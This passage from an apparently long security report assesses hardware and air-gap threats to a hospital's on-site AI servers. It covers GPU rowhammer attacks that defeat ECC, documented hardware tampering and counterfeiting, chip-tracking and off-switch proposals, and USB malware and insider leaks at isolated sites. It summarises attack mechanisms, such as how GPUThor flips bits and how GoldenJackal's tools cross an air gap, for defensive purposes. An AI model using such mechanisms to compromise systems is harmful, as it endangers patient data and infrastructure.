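A server can restrict this last step with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory each device may touch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the three, GeForge, works only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes 1,171 bit flips for GeForge on an RTX 3060, a card for home computers, where the attack opened a command line with full control of the host. The attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) succeeds with the IOMMU on. According to BleepingComputer's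 *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, it exploits newly discovered bugs in NVIDIA's driver, which already runs as trusted software on the server.

ECC still stopped all of these. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that earlier attackers had wasted much of their effort by opening decoy rows, meant to fool the tracker, as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor opens the damaging rows far more often and times the pattern around the moments when the memory chip intervenes.

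| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | With ECC on | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Blocked | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | Blocked | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Blocked | Yes, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Blocked | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Succeeds | Yes, with limits |

The card's ECC appears to check data in groups of 16 bytes. It repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but three can cause it to "correct" the data to a different wrong value. With so many flips, some land in the same group. When Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it wrongly treated as repairable. That one error was enough to take control of the host with the IOMMU on.

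An attacker could also exploit the detected errors, because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the GPU's programs. If the IOMMU is off, a program can use the corrupted page table to reach main memory in that time. The researchers say the IOMMU is commonly off on Ubuntu Linux. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes. Even if the attack fails, a detected error stops everything on that card until someone resets it, and GPUThor caused roughly one such error an hour.

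The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on four models of card with ECC on. Lin and colleagues showed this only on the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on, so the results for those cards with ECC are estimates. The A5000, one of the three, had more than three times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A6000 and would probably do worse.

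GPUThor produced no flips on the other kinds of card tested, including those with high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. GPUHammer had also found none on an A100. If the hospital bought data-centre cards, no published attack of this family works on them. They may still be vulnerable to later attacks, since better attacks alone raised the flip count on the A6000 from 16 to more than 114,000 per gigabyte in about a year.

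The hospital's doctors can't launch these attacks, since they only send text to the model and never run their own programs on the GPU. The likely source of an attack is a malicious software package that arrives with an update, or a researcher with an account on the server. Keeping outside code off the clinical GPUs is therefore the most useful precaution, though ECC and the IOMMU should also be on. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in the card's count of corrected errors, though a failing chip may equally be the cause. Lin and colleagues warn that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and that three-bit errors don't cause the card to replace bad rows.

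Vulnerability scanners may not help with GPUThor, because most of them look for CVE numbers. NVIDIA's guidance on the attack has no CVE number, according to OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among research institutions. The Next Web reports that the attack code will become public on 15 November 2026.

### What an ordinary buyer can test

A buyer can check firmware and the identity of parts fairly well. The manufacturer can confirm serial numbers, and recent data-centre GPUs can produce an attestation report that a counterfeit can't easily fake. The report covers only the GPU and its firmware, so it wouldn't reveal tampering with the board around it or with NVIDIA's own design.

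Before the servers hold any patient data, the hospital can download fresh copies of the firmware, verify the manufacturer's signature and install them. Checking the version number that the installed firmware reports is a weaker test, because malicious firmware can report a false one. A technician who suspects tampering can switch the server off and read the flash chip directly with an external device, which doesn't depend on the suspect code. This takes some skill, so a hospital would probably hire someone to do it.

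The hospital can partly check its boards by photographing its two servers, which should be identical, and looking for a component that only one has. This would reveal a crude addition to one machine, such as an interposer, but not a change made to the whole batch. Most hospital staff also wouldn't recognise a substituted part the size of a grain of rice.

The hospital can hardly test the circuitry because it has no design files, and the thorough method would destroy a GPU that may have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Running a fixed set of questions every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones is cheap and should catch damaged weights and some faulty chips. It won't catch a Trojan that activates only on a trigger nobody at the hospital knows.

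The imbalance matters less than it seems, because altering a chip at the foundry is slow, expensive and a poor way to attack one regional hospital. Altering its firmware is cheaper, and attackers have already exploited a flaw in a baseboard management controller (BMC). A hospital with two days to check new servers should spend nearly all of that time on the firmware and on who can reach the BMCs.

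## Case reports of tampered, counterfeit and distrusted hardware

Laboratory tests show which changes to a server are possible. Evidence of whether anyone makes them in practice comes from cases in which someone altered, faked or diverted real equipment before it reached its buyer. The best-documented cases involve network equipment and pagers. The public record on AI hardware so far consists mostly of smuggling and accusations.

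### Who makes an AI server

A GPU server passes through a long chain of companies, and at some stages nearly every buyer depends on the same one:

| Stage | Who does it | Could a buyer go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA, with AMD a distant second | Yes, though much AI software works best on NVIDIA chips |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the newest chips | No |
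| Foundry | TSMC, which makes the data-centre GPUs of both NVIDIA and AMD | No |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The GPU designer chooses among the three |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Hardly |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron | The server maker chooses |
| BMC chip | ASPEED supplies most of the market | Some server makers use another design |
| Integration | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others | Yes |
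| Sale and delivery | Resellers and freight carriers | Yes |

The hospital can choose freely only near the end of this chain. If it had bought one server with NVIDIA GPUs from Lenovo and another with AMD GPUs from Supermicro, a dishonest reseller could have tampered with only one of them. TSMC would still have made the GPUs in both, and both would probably have had BMC chips from ASPEED.

Dependence on one firm has an upside, since TSMC has more to lose from a scandal than any of its customers and can afford better security than a small rival, but it isn't immune. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) lists the malware that hit TSMC in 2018 among its examples of supply chain attacks, and traces it to software from an outside supplier. The malware halted production lines, but nobody has suggested that it altered a chip.

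In the same study, 78 percent of participants (probably 14 of 18) said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. The participants came from only 13 organisations, and the question covered software and data as well as hardware.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, lists tampering before installation among the attack methods that defenders neglect. The report includes tampering with cables, cooling and power systems, and describes parts made in China as especially risky. This is relevant to the hospital, where a building contractor may buy the cooling units without consulting the IT department.

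### Documented tampering and fraud

The clearest evidence of interdiction (intercepting equipment in transit to alter it) concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA). In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* described the practice and published extracts from an internal catalogue of NSA implants. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA manager's 2010 account, leaked by Edward Snowden. According to the manager, the agency diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret site, installed implants, repacked the goods and sent them on to the target. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box.

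The catalogue, which dates from about 2008, offered firmware implants for Dell and Hewlett-Packard servers. It also advertised a USB plug with a hidden radio for bridging air gaps, at about $20,000 each in batches of 50. An agency that can physically open the equipment does not need Guri's covert channels, because it can add a transmitter.

These documents are strong evidence because the agency wrote them for its own staff. They don't show how many shipments the agency intercepted, and they are too old to show what it does now. Cisco later said that it shipped some sensitive customers' equipment to unrelated addresses to hide the real buyer from interceptors. That precaution would make sense for a military hospital abroad but is probably excessive for a regional hospital.

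Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, pleaded guilty in 2023 to selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, he imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them through at least 19 companies and dozens of online storefronts. Many were older or used Cisco products that counterfeiters had altered to pass as newer models, sometimes adding parts to get past Cisco's authenticity checks. The buyers included hospitals, schools and the US military, which used some of the devices in systems supporting combat aircraft.

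Prosecutors described equipment that failed or slowed networks, and did not accuse Aksoy of spying. The Finnish security company F-Secure also found no backdoor in two counterfeit Cisco switches it took apart in 2020, after a customer noticed that some switches had stopped working following a software update. Both counterfeits were built to bypass the check that Cisco's software makes at startup. Bypassing it still leaves a device open to anyone who later wants to install malicious code.

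The pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024 are the most extreme case. Members of the armed group Hezbollah carried them because they thought mobile phones were too easy to track. The pagers had the brand name of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The battery packs contained hidden explosive. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day, and the two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel's prime minister acknowledged in November 2024 that he had approved the operation.

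Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. The attackers had set up the supplier themselves, so they didn't need to break into a factory or intercept a shipment. A buyer who checked only the brand would miss this, because Gold Apollo had licensed its genuine brand. Building a false supplier takes years, though, and makes sense only against a target worth the effort.

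### The disputed Supermicro implants

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company whose boards came from subcontractors in China. The chips supposedly gave attackers access through the BMC. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources and said that nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received altered boards.

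Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, including the models in the article, and announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said he was uneasy because the article closely matched hypothetical examples he had given the reporter. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further claims about Supermicro in 2021, which the company also rejected.

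The attack is feasible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant on the wires between a server's BMC and its firmware chip, which altered the firmware as the BMC read it. But nobody has publicly shown an altered board in eight years, which makes it hard to believe that such boards reached nearly 30 companies. A single surviving board would settle the matter, and many people would have had the chance and the motive to produce one. The story is unproven and its central claim is probably wrong, though it may be based on some narrower incident.

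### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called the chip's backdoor risks. According to TRT World (2025), a Turkish broadcaster, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

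NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoor giving anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). A few days later, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also denied that any of its GPUs had a hidden shut-off function and argued that none ever should.

Neither side offered much evidence that an outsider could check. The regulator didn't describe any test or suspicious component, and a proposal by American politicians is poor evidence of what a Chinese customer's chip contains. NVIDIA's denial is credible mainly because discovery would ruin its business, but a buyer can't confirm it because much of the GPU's firmware is closed.

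Both governments also had reasons unrelated to any defect. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so a security warning about an American one serves its industrial policy whether or not it is true. By December 2026 the question mattered much less commercially, because NVIDIA had stopped selling even the more advanced H200 under its export licences and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had, however, earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October. These figures come from Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

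Later reports concern what NVIDIA could build rather than what the H20 contains. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that of course they could carry out the tracking he wanted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the same requirements untested and potentially infeasible. NVIDIA didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's questions.

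### Location checks and shut-off functions

Supporters want built-in location checks mainly to stop smuggling. FDD Action (2026), a conservative foreign-policy group in Washington, backs the proposed Chip Security Act because it would make export controls more effective. An exporter can declare where a chip is going, but the US government has no reliable way to find out where it ended up.

One way to check a chip's location is for a server in a known place to send it a challenge, which the chip signs with its own key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip must be less than about 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. The method can show that a chip is near Singapore, for example, but not its address.

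The American proposal has become milder with each draft. The May 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have had the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. A July House redraft gave the department a year and accepted on-site inventories as an alternative to electronic checks. It also stated that the Act did not direct the department to require a shut-off function or geofencing, which disables a device outside a set area.

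By June 2026 the bill's main sponsor, Huizenga (2026), had added a study of costs and feasibility before any rule, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. His text doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. It doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware, but it doesn't forbid this either, which leaves officials some room to demand a shut-off function. Eastland reports that in December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

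On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would itself require some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect sites after delivery. In 2025 the company had defended such tools as optional software under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for these companies.

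A shut-off function would go further. For Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the aim is to stop large-scale misuse of stolen or diverted chips, and the proposed design assumes that some of those chips will be shielded and offline. A remote "off" signal would never reach them. The design therefore puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip, and each one stops working unless it regularly receives permission:

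1. When the chip is switched on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authorising body.
3. That body signs the number, and the signature serves as a licence for that block alone.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data.

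An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Nobody has built such a chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says this kind of on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Ansari adds that it appeals to regulators partly because cloud companies' billing records, which already show who is using a lot of computing power, don't cover machines that organisations run themselves.

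Such a switch could also protect an owner. If stolen GPUs stopped working, the hospital's servers would be worth much less to a burglar. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealer in Ukraine and then found that the dealer had locked it remotely.

NVIDIA's main objection is that a built-in shut-off would help hackers and be a permanent flaw that the owner can't remove. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. That flaw shows how such a control can fail more than how it can harm an owner. A closer example comes from Poland, where security researchers reported in 2023 that software in some trains disabled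 the trains when their GPS coordinates placed them in competitors' repair workshops. The manufacturer, Newag, denies having put the code there.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly argues that mandatory location checks could create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips run. The risk depends heavily on the design, since a reporting tool with administrator rights on every server gives an attacker far more to use than a signed reply to a timing challenge. Huizenga's text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. That record could be sensitive for a military hospital even if the chips were secure.

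To protect owners, Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work, copy data or alter results. The paper lists attacks that make this hard to achieve. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. A saboteur could add a backdoor during manufacture and use it to misuse the blocks, and a cut in communications would stop the supply of licences. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places, auditing finished chips, and issuing licences that last for days, which could be delivered on storage devices in an emergency.

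For an air-gapped hospital, that emergency measure would be the normal routine. Sixteen GPUs with 10,000 blocks each would produce 160,000 random numbers at a time, which take up less than 3 MB and fit on any drive. But a power cut resets the allowance to zero, so no GPU would work until someone had carried the numbers out of the building and brought the licences back. Even a hospital with generators large enough for the servers would lose the use of them during that trip. Petrie's design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but it would also inconvenience a site with only sixteen.

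A location check is much easier to comply with. An isolated GPU can't answer a challenge over the internet, but Huizenga's text allows periodic on-site inventories, and a hospital can count sixteen GPUs in a few minutes.

### Resold, relabelled and smuggled accelerators

AI chip smuggling is well established, partly because NVIDIA has acknowledged it. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him attributing the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer".

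Individual cases are less certain. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, after some of NVIDIA's inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. That case concerns export controls and does not support the 2018 story about implants.

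The US government has also used some interdiction methods against smugglers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others inside the servers. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits a US criminal complaint from the same month, in which one alleged smuggler warned another to look carefully for a tracker. The authorities chose the shipments individually, so this isn't evidence that ordinary buyers receive servers with trackers.

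The search for trackers may matter more to the eventual buyer of such a machine than the trackers themselves. A reseller who opens a server to look for one breaks its seals and gains access to its components, and the buyer can't tell whether the reseller did anything besides remove a tracker. NVIDIA has said it provides service and support only for authorised products, so the buyer may also have trouble getting repairs and some updates.

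Most smuggled accelerators go to China, so a hospital in Europe or America is more likely to come across a refurbished or resold accelerator than a smuggled one. Even hardware with an innocent history can have old firmware, a previous administrator's account on the BMC, or memory worn out by years of constant load. Sellers of gaming cards have also long passed off old models as newer ones by rewriting their firmware, and repairers have found chips engraved with false markings. A speed test usually exposes this kind of fraud, as does the attestation report of a recent data-centre GPU, but neither covers the rest of the server.

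NVIDIA's new rules for overseas sales may eventually make accelerators easier to trace. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what happens to a customer who breaks them. The rules apply to large overseas cloud companies, so they don't cover a small reseller offering a hospital two used servers at a discount.

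### How the cases came to light

Buyers' inspections played little part in making these cases public. An insider leaked the NSA manager's account. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments of counterfeit Cisco devices on their way to Aksoy's companies, and Cisco had repeatedly written to him. F-Secure's customer noticed the fake switches only because they broke. The tampering with the pagers became public because they exploded, although some news reports said the attackers acted early because they feared Hezbollah was growing suspicious.

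The record contains much more fraud than espionage because fraud is easier to detect. Counterfeiters sell in bulk and their products fail, so they get caught. An intelligence agency that alters one server for one target wants it to work perfectly for years, and if it succeeds, nobody reports it. The known cases are therefore a minimum and cannot be used to estimate what share of servers arrive altered. The lack of reports is not evidence of widespread tampering either, because there would also be few reports if hardly anyone tampered with AI servers. The cost of tampering suggests that most buyers are never targets.

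The hospital should consider fraud much more likely than espionage, and a discount on hardware with no clear history is a better warning sign than a part being made in China. Purchasing rules can deal with most fraud. The hospital should keep its photographs of the boards on arrival and the firmware fingerprints, so that it can check its own machines if someone later publishes details of an implant in that model.

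## Case reports of breaches at isolated and guarded sites

An attacker who hasn't altered a server before delivery has to reach it once it is running. Investigators have reconstructed how malicious software got into isolated networks at a US military command, an Iranian nuclear plant and an embassy in Belarus. Court files and regulators' findings describe people who carried data out of guarded sites by hand. Nobody has reported that any of these sites ran AI, but like the hospital, they depended on a gap that only approved drives and trusted staff should cross.

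### agent.btz

In autumn 2008 the US military discovered a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on its ordinary and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, revealed the breach two years later. The Pentagon news item *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that he considered it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Lynn said the worm arrived on a flash drive that someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

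Getting the malware onto the classified network took no special skill. CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, which reprints a Pentagon news item, reports Lynn's explanation that someone used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified network. Windows then had a feature called autorun, which started programs on a newly inserted drive, so plugging in the drive could be enough to infect a computer.

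The same drives could bring data back. Kaspersky's *Agent.btz* explains that when the worm could not send data directly over the internet, it wrote a file to every flash drive plugged into an infected computer, containing details of that computer and a log of the worm's activity. When the drive reached another infected computer, the worm copied the file there. Staff doing their normal work could therefore carry information about a classified machine to a connected one.

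The Washington Post reported in 2011 that NSA analysts had found the worm when it tried to contact its makers from inside a classified network. Much else is uncertain. In a popular story, a spy left the drive in a car park, but Kaspersky could not confirm this, and the trade publication MeriTalk places the drive in Afghanistan. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, quotes officers from the clean-up who were not sure that a foreign government was responsible or that any data had got out. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but wouldn't give the evidence. Kaspersky still detected the worm in 107 countries in 2013, so it could also have reached a base by accident.

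The worm was crude, and the security company Symantec had put its family in the lowest risk class. The Pentagon still needed nearly 14 months to remove it and banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The cleanup was difficult partly because General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, couldn't find out in over a month how many computers were on the network. The hospital could count its own computers in an afternoon, and it should do so before an infection occurs.

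### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm damaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien explain in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that it reprogrammed programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. Engineers load programs into these controllers from Windows computers that usually aren't on any network, so the worm had to reach one of those computers first.

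Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the machines it had passed through. Symantec's researchers used the logs to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* adds that every infection in the sample began with one of ten computers, which the attackers had infected between June 2009 and May 2010. Three of these were at a single site, which suggested to Symantec that someone had plugged the same USB stick into all three.

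Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) uses logs to show that every Stuxnet infection began outside the Natanz plant, contrary to early reports that the worm had escaped from it. The attackers apparently infected companies connected with the plant and relied on somebody to carry the worm inside. It then spread over local networks and on removable drives until it reached an engineer's computer, and from there it got into the controllers.

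An earlier version of Stuxnet had fewer ways to spread. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes how it infected the project files where engineers keep their controller programs, so an engineer could carry the worm into the plant on a drive with his own work. An insider may also have helped. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk, citing unnamed intelligence sources, reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who got an early version into Natanz.

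The sabotage could work without sending any data back to the attackers. Copies of the malware on internet-connected computers reported to the attackers' servers, but the copies inside the plant already contained their instructions. Infected machines on a local network could also update one another, so a newer version that arrived on one drive could spread to the other machines without the internet.

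VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, found Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining an Iranian customer's computers that kept restarting. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), a preview of the full report, Symantec's investigation began when VirusBlokAda announced the discovery in July. By the end of September the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Its makers were targeting one plant, and the worm became public because it spread so far beyond that plant. Version 0.5 spread less and stayed hidden longer. Symantec traced it back to 2007 and first described it in 2013.

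### GoldenJackal

In October 2024 ESET described tools that a group called GoldenJackal had used against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019. ESET reconstructed the route in these steps:

1. The attackers infect an embassy computer that has internet access. ESET couldn't establish how.
2. When someone inserts a USB drive, a worm copies itself onto it along with a program that ESET named GoldenDealer. ESET never saw this worm, but a later one from the same group hides a folder on the drive and takes over its name and icon.
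3. A member of staff plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens what looks like the folder, which starts GoldenDealer there.
4. GoldenDealer writes a description of the isolated computer to a hidden place on the drive.
5. Back on the connected computer, GoldenDealer sends that description to the attackers' server, which returns more programs.
6. On the drive's next trip across, GoldenDealer runs those programs without anyone having to click.

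One tool on the connected computer collected documents from the drive and sent them out. It also looked for files that hold encryption keys and certificates, which are small and can help attackers get into other systems. ESET inferred that another program had copied files from the isolated computers to the drive but never found it, so there is better evidence of how the attackers got in than of what they took.

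ESET discovered all this through the connected computers. In May 2022 it detected unfamiliar tools at a government organisation in a European Union country. The attackers later used a tool that resembled one Kaspersky had already documented, and ESET followed that link back to the embassy. By then the tools had been out of public view for years. ESET describes both toolsets as designed for isolated systems, though it also says that GoldenAce, the program in the European set that spread by USB, wasn't built specifically for them.

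### How much malware of this kind is known

ESET (2021) compared every publicly known set of malware that could pass data between an isolated computer and an attacker. It found 17, four of which had emerged in the first half of 2020. All 17 targeted Windows, carried data on USB drives and served some form of espionage. More than three quarters used autorun or malicious shortcut files, which can start a program when Windows displays them. About half could only bring data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what to steal. In a few cases there was no connected computer, and ESET concluded that an accomplice had carried the drive in.

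ESET found no case of attackers using a covert channel such as radio or sound, and it advises defenders to deal with drives first. This is the best available evidence for giving Guri's attacks low priority at the hospital. The finding about Windows offers limited reassurance to a hospital whose AI servers run Linux, because its terminals and the administrators' workstation probably run Windows. Security companies also learn most from the machines their products protect, which mostly run Windows.

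The GoldenJackal tools from the embassy weren't on the 2021 list, so the total is now at least 18. In 2023 Kaspersky reported that attackers had tampered with the software on a type of encrypted USB drive that government bodies in the Asia-Pacific region used to move data securely. An approved, encrypted drive protects its contents if someone loses it, but it can still deliver malware.

In the case closest to the example hospital, also from 2023, the Israeli security company Check Point traced an infection at a European hospital to an employee who had shared his slides on a USB drive at a conference in Asia. A colleague's infected computer copied a Chinese espionage group's worm to the drive, and the employee brought it back to the hospital. Check Point concluded that the group probably hadn't targeted the hospital. ESET's count excludes worms that can reach an isolated machine but can't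 report back. These worms are probably much more common than purpose-built tools, so an air-gapped hospital is likely to encounter one long before it encounters GoldenJackal.

### Insiders who copied classified data

Malware needs a route across the gap, and a person with a login doesn't. Three Americans copied large amounts of classified material from networks that were separate from the internet:

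| Person | Access | How the data left | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with access to classified databases | Rewritable CDs, then her own laptop and the internet | A block on writing to discs, and an alarm for bulk copying |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor with administrator privileges at an NSA site in Hawaii | Thumb drives according to officials, memory cards according to his memoir | A second person's approval for copying by administrators, and up-to-date monitoring |
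| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Air National Guard computer technician with a Top Secret clearance | Notes and printed pages, some of which he photographed at home | Checks on printing, and supervisors who reported what they had seen |

Manning copied the first large sets of war reports in January 2010, while the thumb-drive ban that followed agent.btz was still in force. The ban did not cover CDs, which soldiers in Iraq regularly used to move data between systems. Manning has described labelling a disc as Lady Gaga music. Blocking one kind of media helps against a worm that depends on it, but a person can switch to another.

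Snowden's job gave him reasons to access files that weren't his. In 2014 the New York Times reported that he had used cheap software to search the network and copy files automatically, and that the Hawaii site hadn't yet received newer monitoring tools that might have detected this. The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents. After the leak, the NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators.

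Teixeira's case was the least technical. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had seen him taking notes from intelligence material and had told him to stop, but that some of them hadn't told security officials everything they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The report also found that nobody monitored print jobs at his unit. Printing was also a weak point in the case of Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who in October 2024 printed Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, photographed them and passed them on.

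No technical control stopped Manning, Snowden or Teixeira. Manning confided in an online acquaintance who told the authorities, Snowden named himself, and Teixeira's files spread from a private chat group to the rest of the internet. These cases are biased towards people who wanted an audience, and thieves who were quieter or sold to one buyer would have been harder to find.

The hospital's administrators are in Snowden's position, since they can copy every record as part of normal maintenance. Its doctors are in a position closer to Teixeira's, because they can print or photograph anything they see on a terminal. No setting on the AI servers will prevent a photograph, but a log of which records each person opened will narrow down who took it.

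### Stolen servers and discarded disks

Burglars may want the equipment itself. In the nearest well-documented parallel to a theft of AI hardware, burglars took about 600 computers from cryptocurrency-mining data centres in Iceland in the winter of 2017–18. Police arrested 11 people, including a security guard.

US health regulators have published settlements over stolen computers and drives that held patient data. In 2013 burglars stole four unencrypted desktop computers, with data on about four million patients, from an office of Advocate Medical Group near Chicago. Advocate paid $5.55 million to settle that case and two smaller ones. In 2009 thieves took 57 unencrypted hard drives from a network closet that the insurer BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee still used in a building it was leaving. The drives held recordings of customer calls and data on about a million people. The closet had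 card and biometric locks and the building had security staff, but the insurer still paid $1.5 million to settle the case. Encryption would have made both thefts far less serious, because US law generally doesn't require organizations to report a breach of properly encrypted patient data.

Data can also leave a guarded site on equipment that an organisation is replacing. In 2016 the American bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to clear out two data centres. The company passed thousands of devices to a buyer that resold them, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. Morgan Stanley found out in 2017, when a computer consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought some of its drives. When it later replaced servers in its branch offices, it couldn't account for 42 of them. Those servers had an encryption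 feature that the bank had left off for years. A banking regulator fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $35 million in 2022.

In 2010 Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals, a British hospital trust, had about 1,000 old hard drives waiting to be destroyed in a room with a keypad lock. A contractor spent five days on site destroying them, usually with staff watching, but took away at least 252. Some went on sale online with details of HIV patients still on them. The UK's data protection regulator fined the trust £325,000, and the trust never explained how the contractor had got the drives out.

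These cases are better documented than the malware cases because regulators could compel the victims to answer questions. They also suggest that a hospital with two AI servers could most easily lose its whole record store by returning a failed disk to the supplier or selling a server after four years. If the hospital encrypts every disk from the first day, it can make the data unreadable by destroying the key, without depending on a contractor. It should still check each drive that leaves against a list of serial numbers.

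### Networks that were never isolated

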